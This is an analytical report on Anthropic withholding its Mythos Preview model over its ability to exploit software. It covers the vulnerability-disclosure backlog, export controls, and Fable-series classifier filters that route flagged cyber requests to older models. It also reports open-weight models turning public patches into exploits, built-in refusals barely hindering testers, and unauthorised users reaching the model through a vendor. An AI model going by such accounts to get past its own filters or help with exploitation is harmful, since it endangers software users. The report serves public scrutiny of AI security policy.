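Garrity also doubts the share of reports that Anthropic calls valid, because the ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate reports than fixed flaws. This objection is weaker, because the 245 withdrawn reports make up about 9% of the ledger and a correct report can wait months for a fix. But most entries had no final outcome, so the eventual share of valid reports could be higher or lower.

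### The test on classified systems

AISI had no evidence about well-defended networks, but a US government exercise seemed to provide some. On 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner cited as his source General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency (NSA) and US Cyber Command.

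Later that month, an official gave the Associated Press a more limited account, on condition of anonymity. The official said Anthropic had worked with US intelligence agencies on a test through Project Glasswing, and the model had identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours. The official added that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

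Breaking into a system means exploiting a flaw in it, so the accounts differ on the ability that led Anthropic to withhold the model. The official's account doesn't support "almost all", but it doesn't flatly contradict the other account either. The official said only that finding flaws within hours was not the same as exploiting them within hours, and did not say that the model never got in.

Neither source is ideal. Warner is a named senator with access to intelligence briefings, but he was repeating someone else's remark while arguing for mandatory testing of AI models before release. The official spoke directly about the exercise but was anonymous, and readers can't know how much that person saw. Shashank Joshi, who had quoted Warner's remark in The Economist, later warned against reading it literally. Joshi thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools under very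 particular conditions, and regretted leaving out the caveats, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*. By then, social media users were describing a test of the government's own systems as a breach of the NSA.

The agencies probably ran such a test, and the model probably helped them find flaws in sensitive systems quickly. Nobody has published how many systems they tested, what access the testers began with, or whether anyone was trying to stop them. Without those details, the exercise can't settle the question that AISI left open.

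### The April results beside later models

Several later models have matched or passed Mythos Preview. By May, GPT-5.5 had finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same score AISI had reported for Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic released a successor, Mythos 5, in June. Epoch AI lists it at 36.7% on CyScenarioBench, a set of end-to-end attack exercises, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, a model outside the Mythos line. The gain from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 was much smaller than the jump that had alarmed Anthropic in the spring.

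Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering to vetted users by October, equals or beats Mythos 5 across the company's internal cybersecurity tests. In its system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on almost all of the card's cybersecurity tests, including the Firefox test and ExploitBench. The model Graham described as too good at exploiting software for general release was already at least two versions behind Anthropic's best when he spoke.

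## Why did Anthropic withhold the model, and do its reasons hold up?

The only reason Graham gave the Council was that the model could exploit software vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave a fuller explanation in the system card, where it wrote that the abilities that made the model valuable to defenders "could, if broadly available, also accelerate offensive exploitation", so it had chosen a small number of partners and put defence first.

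In the announcement published the same day, Anthropic added that it expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers with no commitment to deploying them safely, and that it wanted defenders to start work before then. It made better safeguards a condition of wider release, and by late May the lack of them had become its main explanation. In a 22 May update on Project Glasswing, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and that this was why it had not yet released one to the public.

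Anthropic's written case is that attackers could use the model, that filters could not yet stop them, and that defenders had limited time before rivals caught up. Graham's short account includes only the first claim, which doesn't justify withholding the model by itself. A model that can exploit flaws might still be safe enough to sell if it has reliable filters, which is the position Anthropic took with Fable 5 in June. A council member who heard only the short account would also have no reason to expect the restriction to be temporary.

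The claim about safeguards is the hardest for an outsider to assess. On 22 May Anthropic said it still needed "far stronger safeguards" before a general release. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5. Anthropic had also promised in the May update to release "in the near future", so the new filters may have been nearly ready by then. Or the company may have settled for weaker filters than it had intended. Anthropic gave no standard for the filters in the update, so a reader can't tell which.

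### The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it

Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The policy is Anthropic's set of written rules on the safeguards its models need at given levels of risk.

As far as the card shows, Anthropic could have put the model on sale without breaking its own policy. It had adopted the third version of that policy in February 2026, and Mythos Preview was the first model it assessed under the new version. The assessment covers known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of the same kinds, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that dramatically speeds up research. It does not cover customers breaking into other people's computers, and Anthropic put its cybersecurity results in a separate part of the card. Anthropic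 concluded that catastrophic risk from the listed dangers remained low. For new chemical and biological weapons, it wrote that the risk would stay low even with a general release.

Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk looks incomplete because it doesn't address the one model the company thought too dangerous to sell. A defender could reply that cybercrime is a more ordinary harm than the policy is meant for. The card defines catastrophic risk, for the policy's purposes, as the most severe potential harm from advanced AI, such as a threat to human existence or the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". But in its own announcement Anthropic warned of possibly severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security, and that is not obviously a smaller harm than destabilising global systems.

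Anthropic withheld the model on its own judgement rather than under a written rule, so it could reverse the decision at any time without breaking a commitment. With a written rule, outsiders could ask whether a later model falls under it too. Graham's testimony confirmed what Anthropic did in this case but did not include a threshold for withholding models.

The policy did require Anthropic to publish a risk discussion when it released a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report (a regular assessment of all its models). The discussion must explain how the new model changes the report's analysis. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required*, an online forum post, argues that the company missed the deadline. Anthropic published its discussion on 7 April with the announcement, but the announcement also mentions that many partners had already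 been using the model for several weeks. If that early access counted as deployment, the discussion was late. A late discussion wouldn't have made the model more dangerous, but it would suggest that Anthropic had not thought hard about how its rules apply when a model is released to only some customers.

### The case for letting defenders go first

With the policy out of the picture, the decision rests on an argument about timing:

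1. A general release gives attackers and defenders the same tool on the same day.
2. Attackers can use an exploit as soon as the model has written it.
3. Defenders need longer, because patches take time to write and install.
4. Other developers will soon have comparable models, and some will release them without good safeguards.
5. If defenders get the tool early, attackers will find fewer open flaws when their turn comes.

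Carlini and colleagues expect that language models will eventually help defenders more than attackers, because developers will use them to catch bugs before new code ships. But they thought attackers could come out ahead in the short term "if frontier labs aren’t careful about how they release these models".

Anthropic supports its long-run optimism with the history of fuzzers, tools that feed a program huge amounts of random input to see whether it crashes. People worried that fuzzers would help attackers find flaws faster, and they did, but fuzzers are now a standard part of defence. This precedent also weakens the case for withholding a model, because defenders benefited even though attackers had fuzzers too. To justify a restricted release, Mythos Preview has to differ from fuzzers in some way that matters. The most plausible difference is that a fuzzer only finds the crash and someone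 still needs the skill to turn it into an attack, whereas Mythos Preview could do both.

The third step has the best evidence. The software industry usually keeps a flaw's details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out if that happens sooner. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to design fixes. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The low number of patches was partly due to timing, since most of the 90-day windows were still open, and Anthropic thought it had missed some patches that maintainers released without a public notice. But it also conceded that it was adding work to an already overloaded system.

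### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that important software contains 1,000 serious flaws and that defenders with early access fix 50 a month. After six months, a rival releases a comparable model and attackers start using it. Defenders have fixed 300 flaws by then, so attackers find 700 open. If the first developer had released its model to everyone at the start, attackers would have found all 1,000 open.

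The number of flaws left after the head start is the starting number minus the monthly repairs multiplied by the months of head start. Small changes to the assumptions change the result greatly.

| Change to the example | Flaws open when attackers get a comparable model |
|---|---|
| None | 700 |
| The rival arrives after two months | 900 |
| Defenders fix only 10 a month | 940 |
| Defenders fix 150 a month | 100 |
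| Programmers introduce 20 new flaws a month | 820 |
| Attackers already have a comparable model | 1,000 |

The figures of 700 and 1,000 aren't directly comparable because they count open flaws on different dates. Defenders would also be fixing flaws after a general release, and if they worked at the same speed, 700 would be open after six months under either policy. The benefit of the head start is that attackers don't have the tool during those six months.

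One way to measure the exposure is in flaw-months, each being one flaw that stays open for one month while attackers have the tool. After a general release, 1,000 flaws are open in the first month and the number falls by 50 each month, for a total of 10,500 flaw-months. With the head start, 700 flaws are still open when attackers get the tool, and the total is 5,250, half as many.

Restricting the release can still reduce exposure even if a general release would put the model in the hands of many more defenders, who would fix flaws faster. Suppose wide access doubles the repair rate to 100 a month. The general release then produces 5,500 flaw-months. Under the restricted release, defenders fix 50 flaws a month until the rival's model arrives and 100 a month afterwards, for a total of 2,800 flaw-months, so the head start still cuts exposure by about half.

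Withholding the model gives defenders no head start if attackers already have an equally good one. If the chosen defenders repair almost nothing, the delay only moves the same exposure to a later date. This second problem can affect some software and not the rest. A programme that secures browsers and operating systems may never cover a clinic's booking app, in which case the clinic is just as exposed when attackers get the capability six months later.

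The example also treats a flaw as closed once somebody has fixed it, but the danger lasts until users install the fix. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page collecting the group's research on downloadable AI, summarises a test from 29 October. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A defender who quickly patches thousands of flaws therefore creates thousands of short periods of danger, and the total should fall only when users install the patches.

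The invented repair rate is close to the real one. Maintainers had released 75 patches for serious flaws by 22 May, 45 days after the announcement, or about 50 a month. The true rate was a little lower because some of those patches came before the announcement. But Anthropic projected nearly 3,900 serious flaws in the open-source code it had scanned so far, many more than the 1,000 in the example. At 50 a month, six months of work would have fixed about 300 of them, or 8%.

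That is a fairly small head start. But the estimate is pessimistic, because Anthropic expected many more patches as the 90-day windows ran out, and because open-source projects often rely on volunteers, while companies repairing their own code can move much faster. The count also gives every flaw equal weight, though a remote takeover of a common server matters far more than a crash in an obscure tool. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, so 3,600 open flaws may be nearly as useful to an attacker as 3,900, unless maintainers fixed the worst ones first.

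### Was the model special enough to withhold?

On Sunday 14 June, two days after the US government's export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders asked the Trump administration to lift it. They said the order could help America's adversaries more than it hurt them, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). They also wrote that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at the security tasks at issue. If so, withholding a Mythos model denies attackers little, because they can get a similar model elsewhere.

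The letter, though, came two months after Anthropic's April announcement and objected to a different decision, an order that cut off defenders along with everyone else. A security specialist could sign it and still think Anthropic had been right to withhold Mythos Preview. The phrase is also a claim about rivals, not about danger. If two companies have built models that can attack widely used software, each has a reason to be careful, although neither can achieve as much by being careful alone.

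A stronger version of the same complaint concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.5. As Epoch AI reported in June, some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, and that its launch had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI answered that many of the comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview or tests that were too easy, and that harder tests did show a difference between the two models. The lack of a catastrophe is also weaker evidence than it seems, because victims can take months to discover a break-in, and because Anthropic predicted more frequent and more destructive attacks, not necessarily a single catastrophe.

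Still, GPT-5.5 casts doubt on the six-month assumption. It trailed Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's index by roughly four months of ordinary progress, and the estimates are uncertain enough that the real gap could be smaller.

Another challenge came from the security startup AISLE, which claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Recognising a published flaw is easier than finding it in a large program with no hint that it exists, so the result doesn't show that a small model could have done Mythos Preview's work. But it fits with the other evidence that AI was already good at finding flaws.

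This objection therefore succeeds against only one version of Anthropic's case. The April announcement emphasized the thousands of flaws that Mythos Preview had found. That number is a weak reason for withholding the model, since attackers could already search for flaws with models on general sale. Graham's one-line account was incomplete, but it rightly focused on the model's ability to write exploits. That ability is a much better reason, because there is strong evidence that it improved sharply.

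### How long before anyone can download an equivalent?

Open-weight models are a harder case than closed rivals like GPT-5.5, which can at least have filters that stay in place. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (June 2026), Tom Uren argued that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had issued a joint warning about AI-assisted attacks. Uren took the warning as a sign that the agencies no longer thought anyone could keep these abilities away from malicious users.

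The measurements don't support the claim that the gap between open-weight and proprietary models had "closed". CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity when it came out in June, but significantly weaker than the strongest proprietary American models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, on short tasks that test single skills. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it reached only the level of Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so it was shrinking.

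Open models were also cheaper to run. AISI calculated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, although DeepSeek's model got less far in the attack. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with an open model. The models' built-in refusals did little to hinder the testers.

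In October, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. The leading open model by then was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced on 14 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). That lag would put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of January or February, before Mythos Preview. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have been due between early October and early November. Graham testified to the Council on 5 October, so the expected head start over open models was nearly over by then.

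Those dates are uncertain. AISI warned that its gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, so the delay could be longer. On the other hand, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from further training. If developers can add this much skill without building a new base model, the next jump could come quickly.

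Withholding the model can still be worthwhile if others catch up in half a year, depending on what defenders do in that time. The delay is worth little if maintainers patch 8% of the flaws and a good deal if they patch most of the dangerous ones. The head-start argument already assumes that others will catch up, as Anthropic wrote in April. AISI, which doesn't sell the model, also describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare. Withholding would be "moot" only if the gap were close to zero or defenders had done nothing with it. The open-weight evidence does rule out restricted access as a lasting solution.

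### Who gets the head start?

A gated release requires someone to choose which defenders get access first, and in April Anthropic chose mostly very large companies. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warned that gated releases, along with export controls and heavy-handed guardrails, could concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies. It also warned that focusing on keeping models away from bad actors would divert money and political attention from the weak infrastructure that makes attacks so damaging.

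Anthropic replies that large firms maintain software that everybody else depends on. A patch from Microsoft or Apple protects a small business that has never heard of Project Glasswing, if the business installs it. This is a good answer for shared software, but it doesn't address code that only a small organisation uses, or a security company that has to compete with CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks while those firms have a better model.

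The think tank's second point has some force because of how Anthropic divided its money. The company committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, which pay for finding more flaws, and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Six weeks later, Anthropic itself said that finding flaws was no longer the hard part and that the people who had to fix them were overwhelmed. A dollar of credit probably costs Anthropic less than a dollar, so the imbalance is smaller than 25 to 1, but the programme still gave most of its support to finding flaws, the step that needed it least.

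Defenders outside the programme could still use weaker models that were on general sale. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product for business customers, those customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They were mostly fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for volunteer maintainers. This makes the restricted access less unfair, but it also shows how much defenders can do when a company sells them a good model.

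### Computing costs and publicity

A company can have a sound reason for a decision and also benefit from it in ways it doesn't mention. The system card doesn't rule this out, since it attributes the decision "largely" to the model's cybersecurity abilities and doesn't name the other factors.

One possible reason is a shortage of computing power. The model may have been too expensive to run for millions of customers, and Anthropic may have preferred to cite danger rather than cost. The evidence for this is thin. The high price of Mythos Preview is consistent with high running costs, but equally consistent with a lack of competitors, and Anthropic's announcement gives no figure for what the model cost to run. Anthropic also offered a lot of free usage, which would be odd if it was desperately short of computing power, and it put Fable 5 on general sale nine weeks later. Both facts count against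 a shortage, but neither rules out a temporary one in April. Fifty organisations use far less than the public does, even when the usage is free, and the company may have found more capacity by June.

Publicity is the more plausible of the two. Willison observed on launch day that calling a model too dangerous to release "is a great way to build buzz", but judged the caution warranted in this case. Anthropic did publicize the model. It also used the model in the announcement to support its view that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI, so the danger served a political purpose as well as a commercial one.

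All of this shows that Anthropic stood to gain from the claim, but not that the claim was false. Outside test results count for more here than guesses about motive. Willison also quoted people with no product to promote, including Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer, who said that AI-written security reports had recently gone from obvious rubbish to real findings. He was talking about AI tools in general, not Mythos Preview, so his remark supports the broad worry about AI and security more than the decision to withhold this model.

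By restricting the model, Anthropic gave up whatever ordinary customers would have paid for its best product between April and June. Nobody outside the company can say how much that was, or whether the attention Anthropic got for withholding the model was worth more.

### GPT-2, the earlier model that was "too dangerous"

Some of the suspicion goes back to February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version of it. GPT-2 could continue a passage in fairly convincing prose, and the company feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at OpenAI at the time and co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

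OpenAI released larger versions in May and August 2019 and the full model in November, when it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse. The delay had partly lost its purpose by then, because outside researchers had published their own model of the same size in August.

People often tell this story as a false alarm, and for GPT-2 that is probably fair. A comparable model had been freely available for about three months without causing visible trouble, so the lack of visible trouble from GPT-2 more likely means that the danger was small to begin with than that the delay worked.

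The comparison with Mythos Preview fails because the two companies had different kinds of evidence. OpenAI was guessing how people might use fluent text, while Anthropic had working exploits for software then in use, and some of its results have since held up in other people's tests. The short delay in 2019 is still relevant. OpenAI held back its full model for nine months, and outsiders had matched it after six.

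## Who was given access, and what did they do with it?

A delay like OpenAI's in 2019 is only as useful as the work people do in the meantime. With Mythos Preview, that work fell to Anthropic, the members of Project Glasswing and the open-source maintainers who received Anthropic's reports. By November, Anthropic was reporting flaws in open-source software much faster than maintainers were fixing them.

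### The members and the money

Anthropic named eleven launch partners. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft run large cloud services, Apple makes phones and computers, NVIDIA and Broadcom design chips, Cisco makes networking equipment, and Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike sell security products. The other two are JPMorganChase, a bank, and the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but Anthropic didn't name them in its announcement.

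Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to cover programme members' use of the model during the preview. Afterwards, members would pay the published price of $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) that the model reads and $125 per million that it writes. At those prices, having the model read two million tokens of code and write 200,000 tokens of analysis would cost $75 ($50 for reading and $25 for writing). The full $100 million would pay for about 1.3 million such jobs.

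The $4 million in donations went to organisations that support open-source software. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation received $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation, and the Apache Software Foundation received $1.5 million. Maintainers who wanted to use the model could apply through a separate programme, Claude for Open Source.

Anthropic has said little about how it chose members. In April it described them as organisations that build or maintain critical software. In June it wrote that a successful attack on the code of any member of a second group could be catastrophic, and that for most of them it could affect more than 100 million people. Neither description explains why one qualifying company got in and another didn't. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent the first two months privately lobbying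 Anthropic for access.

### What members could tell other people

Anthropic expected members to search their own code, test finished programs without looking at the source, and simulate attacks on their own systems. It also said they would share with each other what they learned, as far as they could.

A confidentiality agreement limited what members could tell others. Josh Gottheimer, a congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Dario Amodei that members had signed terms barring them from warning other organisations about critical flaws they found. Gottheimer argued that a large hospital with access to the model should be able to warn smaller ones that run similar software. Anthropic then added exceptions for sharing information about urgent threats with trusted partners, according to his office's press release of 18 May 2026, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His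 Concerns*.

If Gottheimer read the terms correctly, a hospital in the programme could have known about a flaw in a neighbouring clinic's software during its first weeks but not been allowed to mention it. The press release doesn't include the agreement, and Gottheimer's office had an interest in presenting the change as a win. But Anthropic added exceptions, so there was very likely a restriction to begin with.

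### What the partners found

Anthropic reported that by 22 May most partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and that the total had passed 10,000. One sentence in the update credits this total to Anthropic and its partners together, while another credits it to the partners alone. The second reading fits better, since most of the roughly 50 partners had each found hundreds of flaws.

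Cloudflare, which carries and protects a large share of web traffic, used the model to find 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks put more than five times the usual number of patches into one release. A partner bank used the model to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account. By June, many partners were also using the model to write patches and to check new code before release.

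Anthropic selected and relayed all these figures. Mozilla's is the most informative because it counts repairs. Anthropic gave no total for how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had confirmed or fixed, so outsiders can't tell how much safer the findings made the partners' products. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the reported flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. A company has to keep some information secret while flaws are open, but it can still publish a count of repairs.

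### One flaw, from discovery to installation

In Anthropic's own scans of open-source software, Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a library (ready-made code that other programs include) that billions of devices use to help keep connections secure. The model also built an exploit that could have let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors.

Under Anthropic's process, a person at Anthropic or an outside security firm then reproduces the problem, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists, and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. WolfSSL's maintainers had released a patch by 22 May, and the flaw has a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

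But the patch only changes wolfSSL. A router maker has to put the new version into its product, test it and send out an update, and then the router's owner has to install it. With billions of devices involved, some will probably wait years and others will never get the fix. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers release a fix. It warns that this doesn't guarantee wide installation, and it doesn't publish a count of installations.

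### Where the work piled up

Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) tracks open-source flaws found by all its Claude models, so the totals don't show how many Mythos Preview found. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the first figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, so readers can compare May with November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
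| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws with a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Reported flaws without a patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Each month between those dates, maintainers released about 100 patches, while Anthropic and its security firms sent nearly 650 reports. The share of reported flaws with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. In May, Anthropic said that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average presumably covers only the flaws they had patched, so it leaves out the slow cases.

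Backlogs also formed before flaws reached the maintainers. By November, outside firms had checked only 6,376 of the possible flaws. They had confirmed 6,009 but reported just 1,862 to maintainers. The other 4,100 or so include duplicates and bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed flaws were waiting because nobody had the capacity to report them. Until they are reported, Anthropic knows about weaknesses that the maintainers may not know about. In September, Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

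Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports, nearly two-thirds of the total, to maintainers without having the outside firms check them, and it warns that they may contain false positives. This is hard to reconcile with the policy that governs its reports, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The policy says that each report "generally" reflects a finding that a human researcher has confirmed. In it, Anthropic also promises to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of findings.

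For flaws reported from 1 January 2027, the policy shortens maintainers' deadline from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, with a possible two-week extension. Shorter deadlines make sense if attackers can find the same flaws with other models, but they will be hard on volunteers who already had more reports than they could handle under the 90-day deadline.

### A harsher count

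*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), an article by VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, counts 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, with 15 new fixes in the two months to November. It calls the result a "staggering failure".

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked the figures against Anthropic's dashboard. The 217 are the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger of individual findings, whereas the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch. By the dashboard's count, patches rose by 208 in those two months, from 421 to 629. The 37,966 is also a poor denominator, because most of those findings are unchecked and have not been seen by any maintainer. The share of reported flaws with a patch is a fairer measure, and it is still low, at 12%.

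VulnCheck also takes a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people were finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports were waiting in a queue. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. That is embarrassing for a different reason, because Anthropic had already reported many of these duplicates, so maintainers may have had to deal with the same bug twice.

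By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. The article treats this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But the programme was meant to fix flaws before attackers could use them, so having so few exploited flaws could also mean that it worked.

### What maintainers thought of the reports

Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, has both praised and criticised AI-written security reports. In April, Willison quoted Stenberg on such reports in general: "Less slop but lots of reports. Many of them really good." Stenberg was spending hours a day on them. Mythos Preview's results in curl were less impressive, since three of its five reported findings were false alarms.

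A later batch of reports came from a scanner that Anthropic opened to open-source projects on 8 October. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen traced these figures to a LinkedIn post by Stenberg but couldn't view it. If they are right, at most 15 of the 34 (44%) were vulnerabilities, whereas outside firms had confirmed 94.2% of checked findings as real across all projects. The two rates measure different things, since a firm can confirm a real bug that a maintainer doesn't regard as a security problem but still has to spend time on.

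On 26 October, curl began accepting reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, citing an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. So a well-run project has given up the private stage of coordinated disclosure for these flaws because it takes too much work.

Other maintainers wanted reports sooner, and some asked Anthropic to send its findings without waiting for a human check, which suggests they did not think the findings worthless. By 22 May it had sent 1,129 unchecked reports. Even so, more checking may lead to more repairs. Cornelißen runs a much smaller AI scanning service that checks every finding and prepares reproducible evidence before contacting a maintainer. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them, compared with 12% for Anthropic's reports. However, he has a service to promote, and 120 reports are far easier to check than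 5,000.

In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). Patching is among the fund's main aims. The fund again consists of Claude credits, which can help with writing and testing patches but can't pay volunteers to take time off work to review them.

### Governments and members abroad

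The June expansion added about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. Many came from industries that had been poorly represented at first, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. According to Axios, the programme included more than 200 companies and governments.

Anthropic didn't name the new members. A blog post, *AI Found 10,000 Critical Bugs. Most Still Aren't Fixed* (2026), lists the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among them, but it gets the size of the expansion wrong, so ENISA's membership needs a better source.

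Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing has only two hundred members. In August the company began to let business customers scan their own code with Mythos 5. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't give the model instructions, which makes it harder to use it for an attack. This gives many more defenders some of the benefit without admitting them to Glasswing.

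US agencies had access early on. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) cites reports that by 22 April the NSA and the testing centre CAISI had the model and the Treasury was seeking access. The clearest public example of defensive use is a government test on classified US systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as an authorised exercise rather than a break-in by outsiders. No agency appears to have published how many flaws it fixed as a result. The NSA also gathers intelligence on foreign targets, so its access alone doesn't show that it used the model only for defence.

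Civilian agencies may have been slower to get the model. After a closed briefing and live demonstration in May, a House Homeland Security Committee aide told CyberScoop that it was urgent for federal agencies, including civilian cyber defenders, to have access to the most advanced American models.

Since October, Glasswing's members have been moving to the top tier of a broader scheme, where they keep their access to current models without a new review. Anthropic and the US government jointly conduct an in-depth review of new applicants for that tier, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The company also considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

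Admission for a power company in Europe or Asia therefore depends partly on the US government. Even existing members had reason to worry about this in June, when the government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos 5, ten days after the company announced the programme's international expansion.

### Users outside the vetted group

A few people without Anthropic's approval probably used Mythos Preview from the day it was announced. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported this on 21 April, citing an anonymous source and documents Bloomberg had seen. It said the group belonged to a private online forum and had used the model regularly since gaining access. SiliconANGLE adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity and claimed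 it also had access to other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The company had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's systems. It does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

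There is no public evidence that these users harmed anyone. The episode still weakens the case for a head start. If a few forum members could gain access on the first day, a foreign intelligence service might have done so too, and would have had good reason to keep it secret. Stricter vetting of Glasswing's members would not have prevented the reported access, because it came through a vendor.

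## Do the limits still apply to later Claude models?

Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale. From June, it sold later models in the same line to any customer, with filters on the abilities it considered dangerous, and kept a less filtered version for vetted users. It was now restricting certain uses rather than the whole model, and in September it stopped restricting one of the most important of those uses. On 30 November, it paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters improve.

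### One model under two names

Each Mythos-class release since June has followed the pattern of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with one underlying model and two sets of safeguards.

| Date | Sold to everyone | Security work the filters redirected | Vetted version and its first users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Finding flaws, writing exploits and other attack tasks | Mythos 5, for members of Project Glasswing |
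| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Writing exploits, penetration testing, and searching finished programs for flaws without their source code | Mythos 5.1, for a group of vetted US organisations |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Writing exploits, penetration testing and other high-risk tasks, with fewer blocks overall | Mythos 5.2, for organisations that pass a verification programme |

Fable's filters are classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When one flags a cybersecurity request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. At first Opus 4.8 also answered flagged requests about biology and chemistry, but flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5. Anthropic said at the June launch that the filters also check for distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers.

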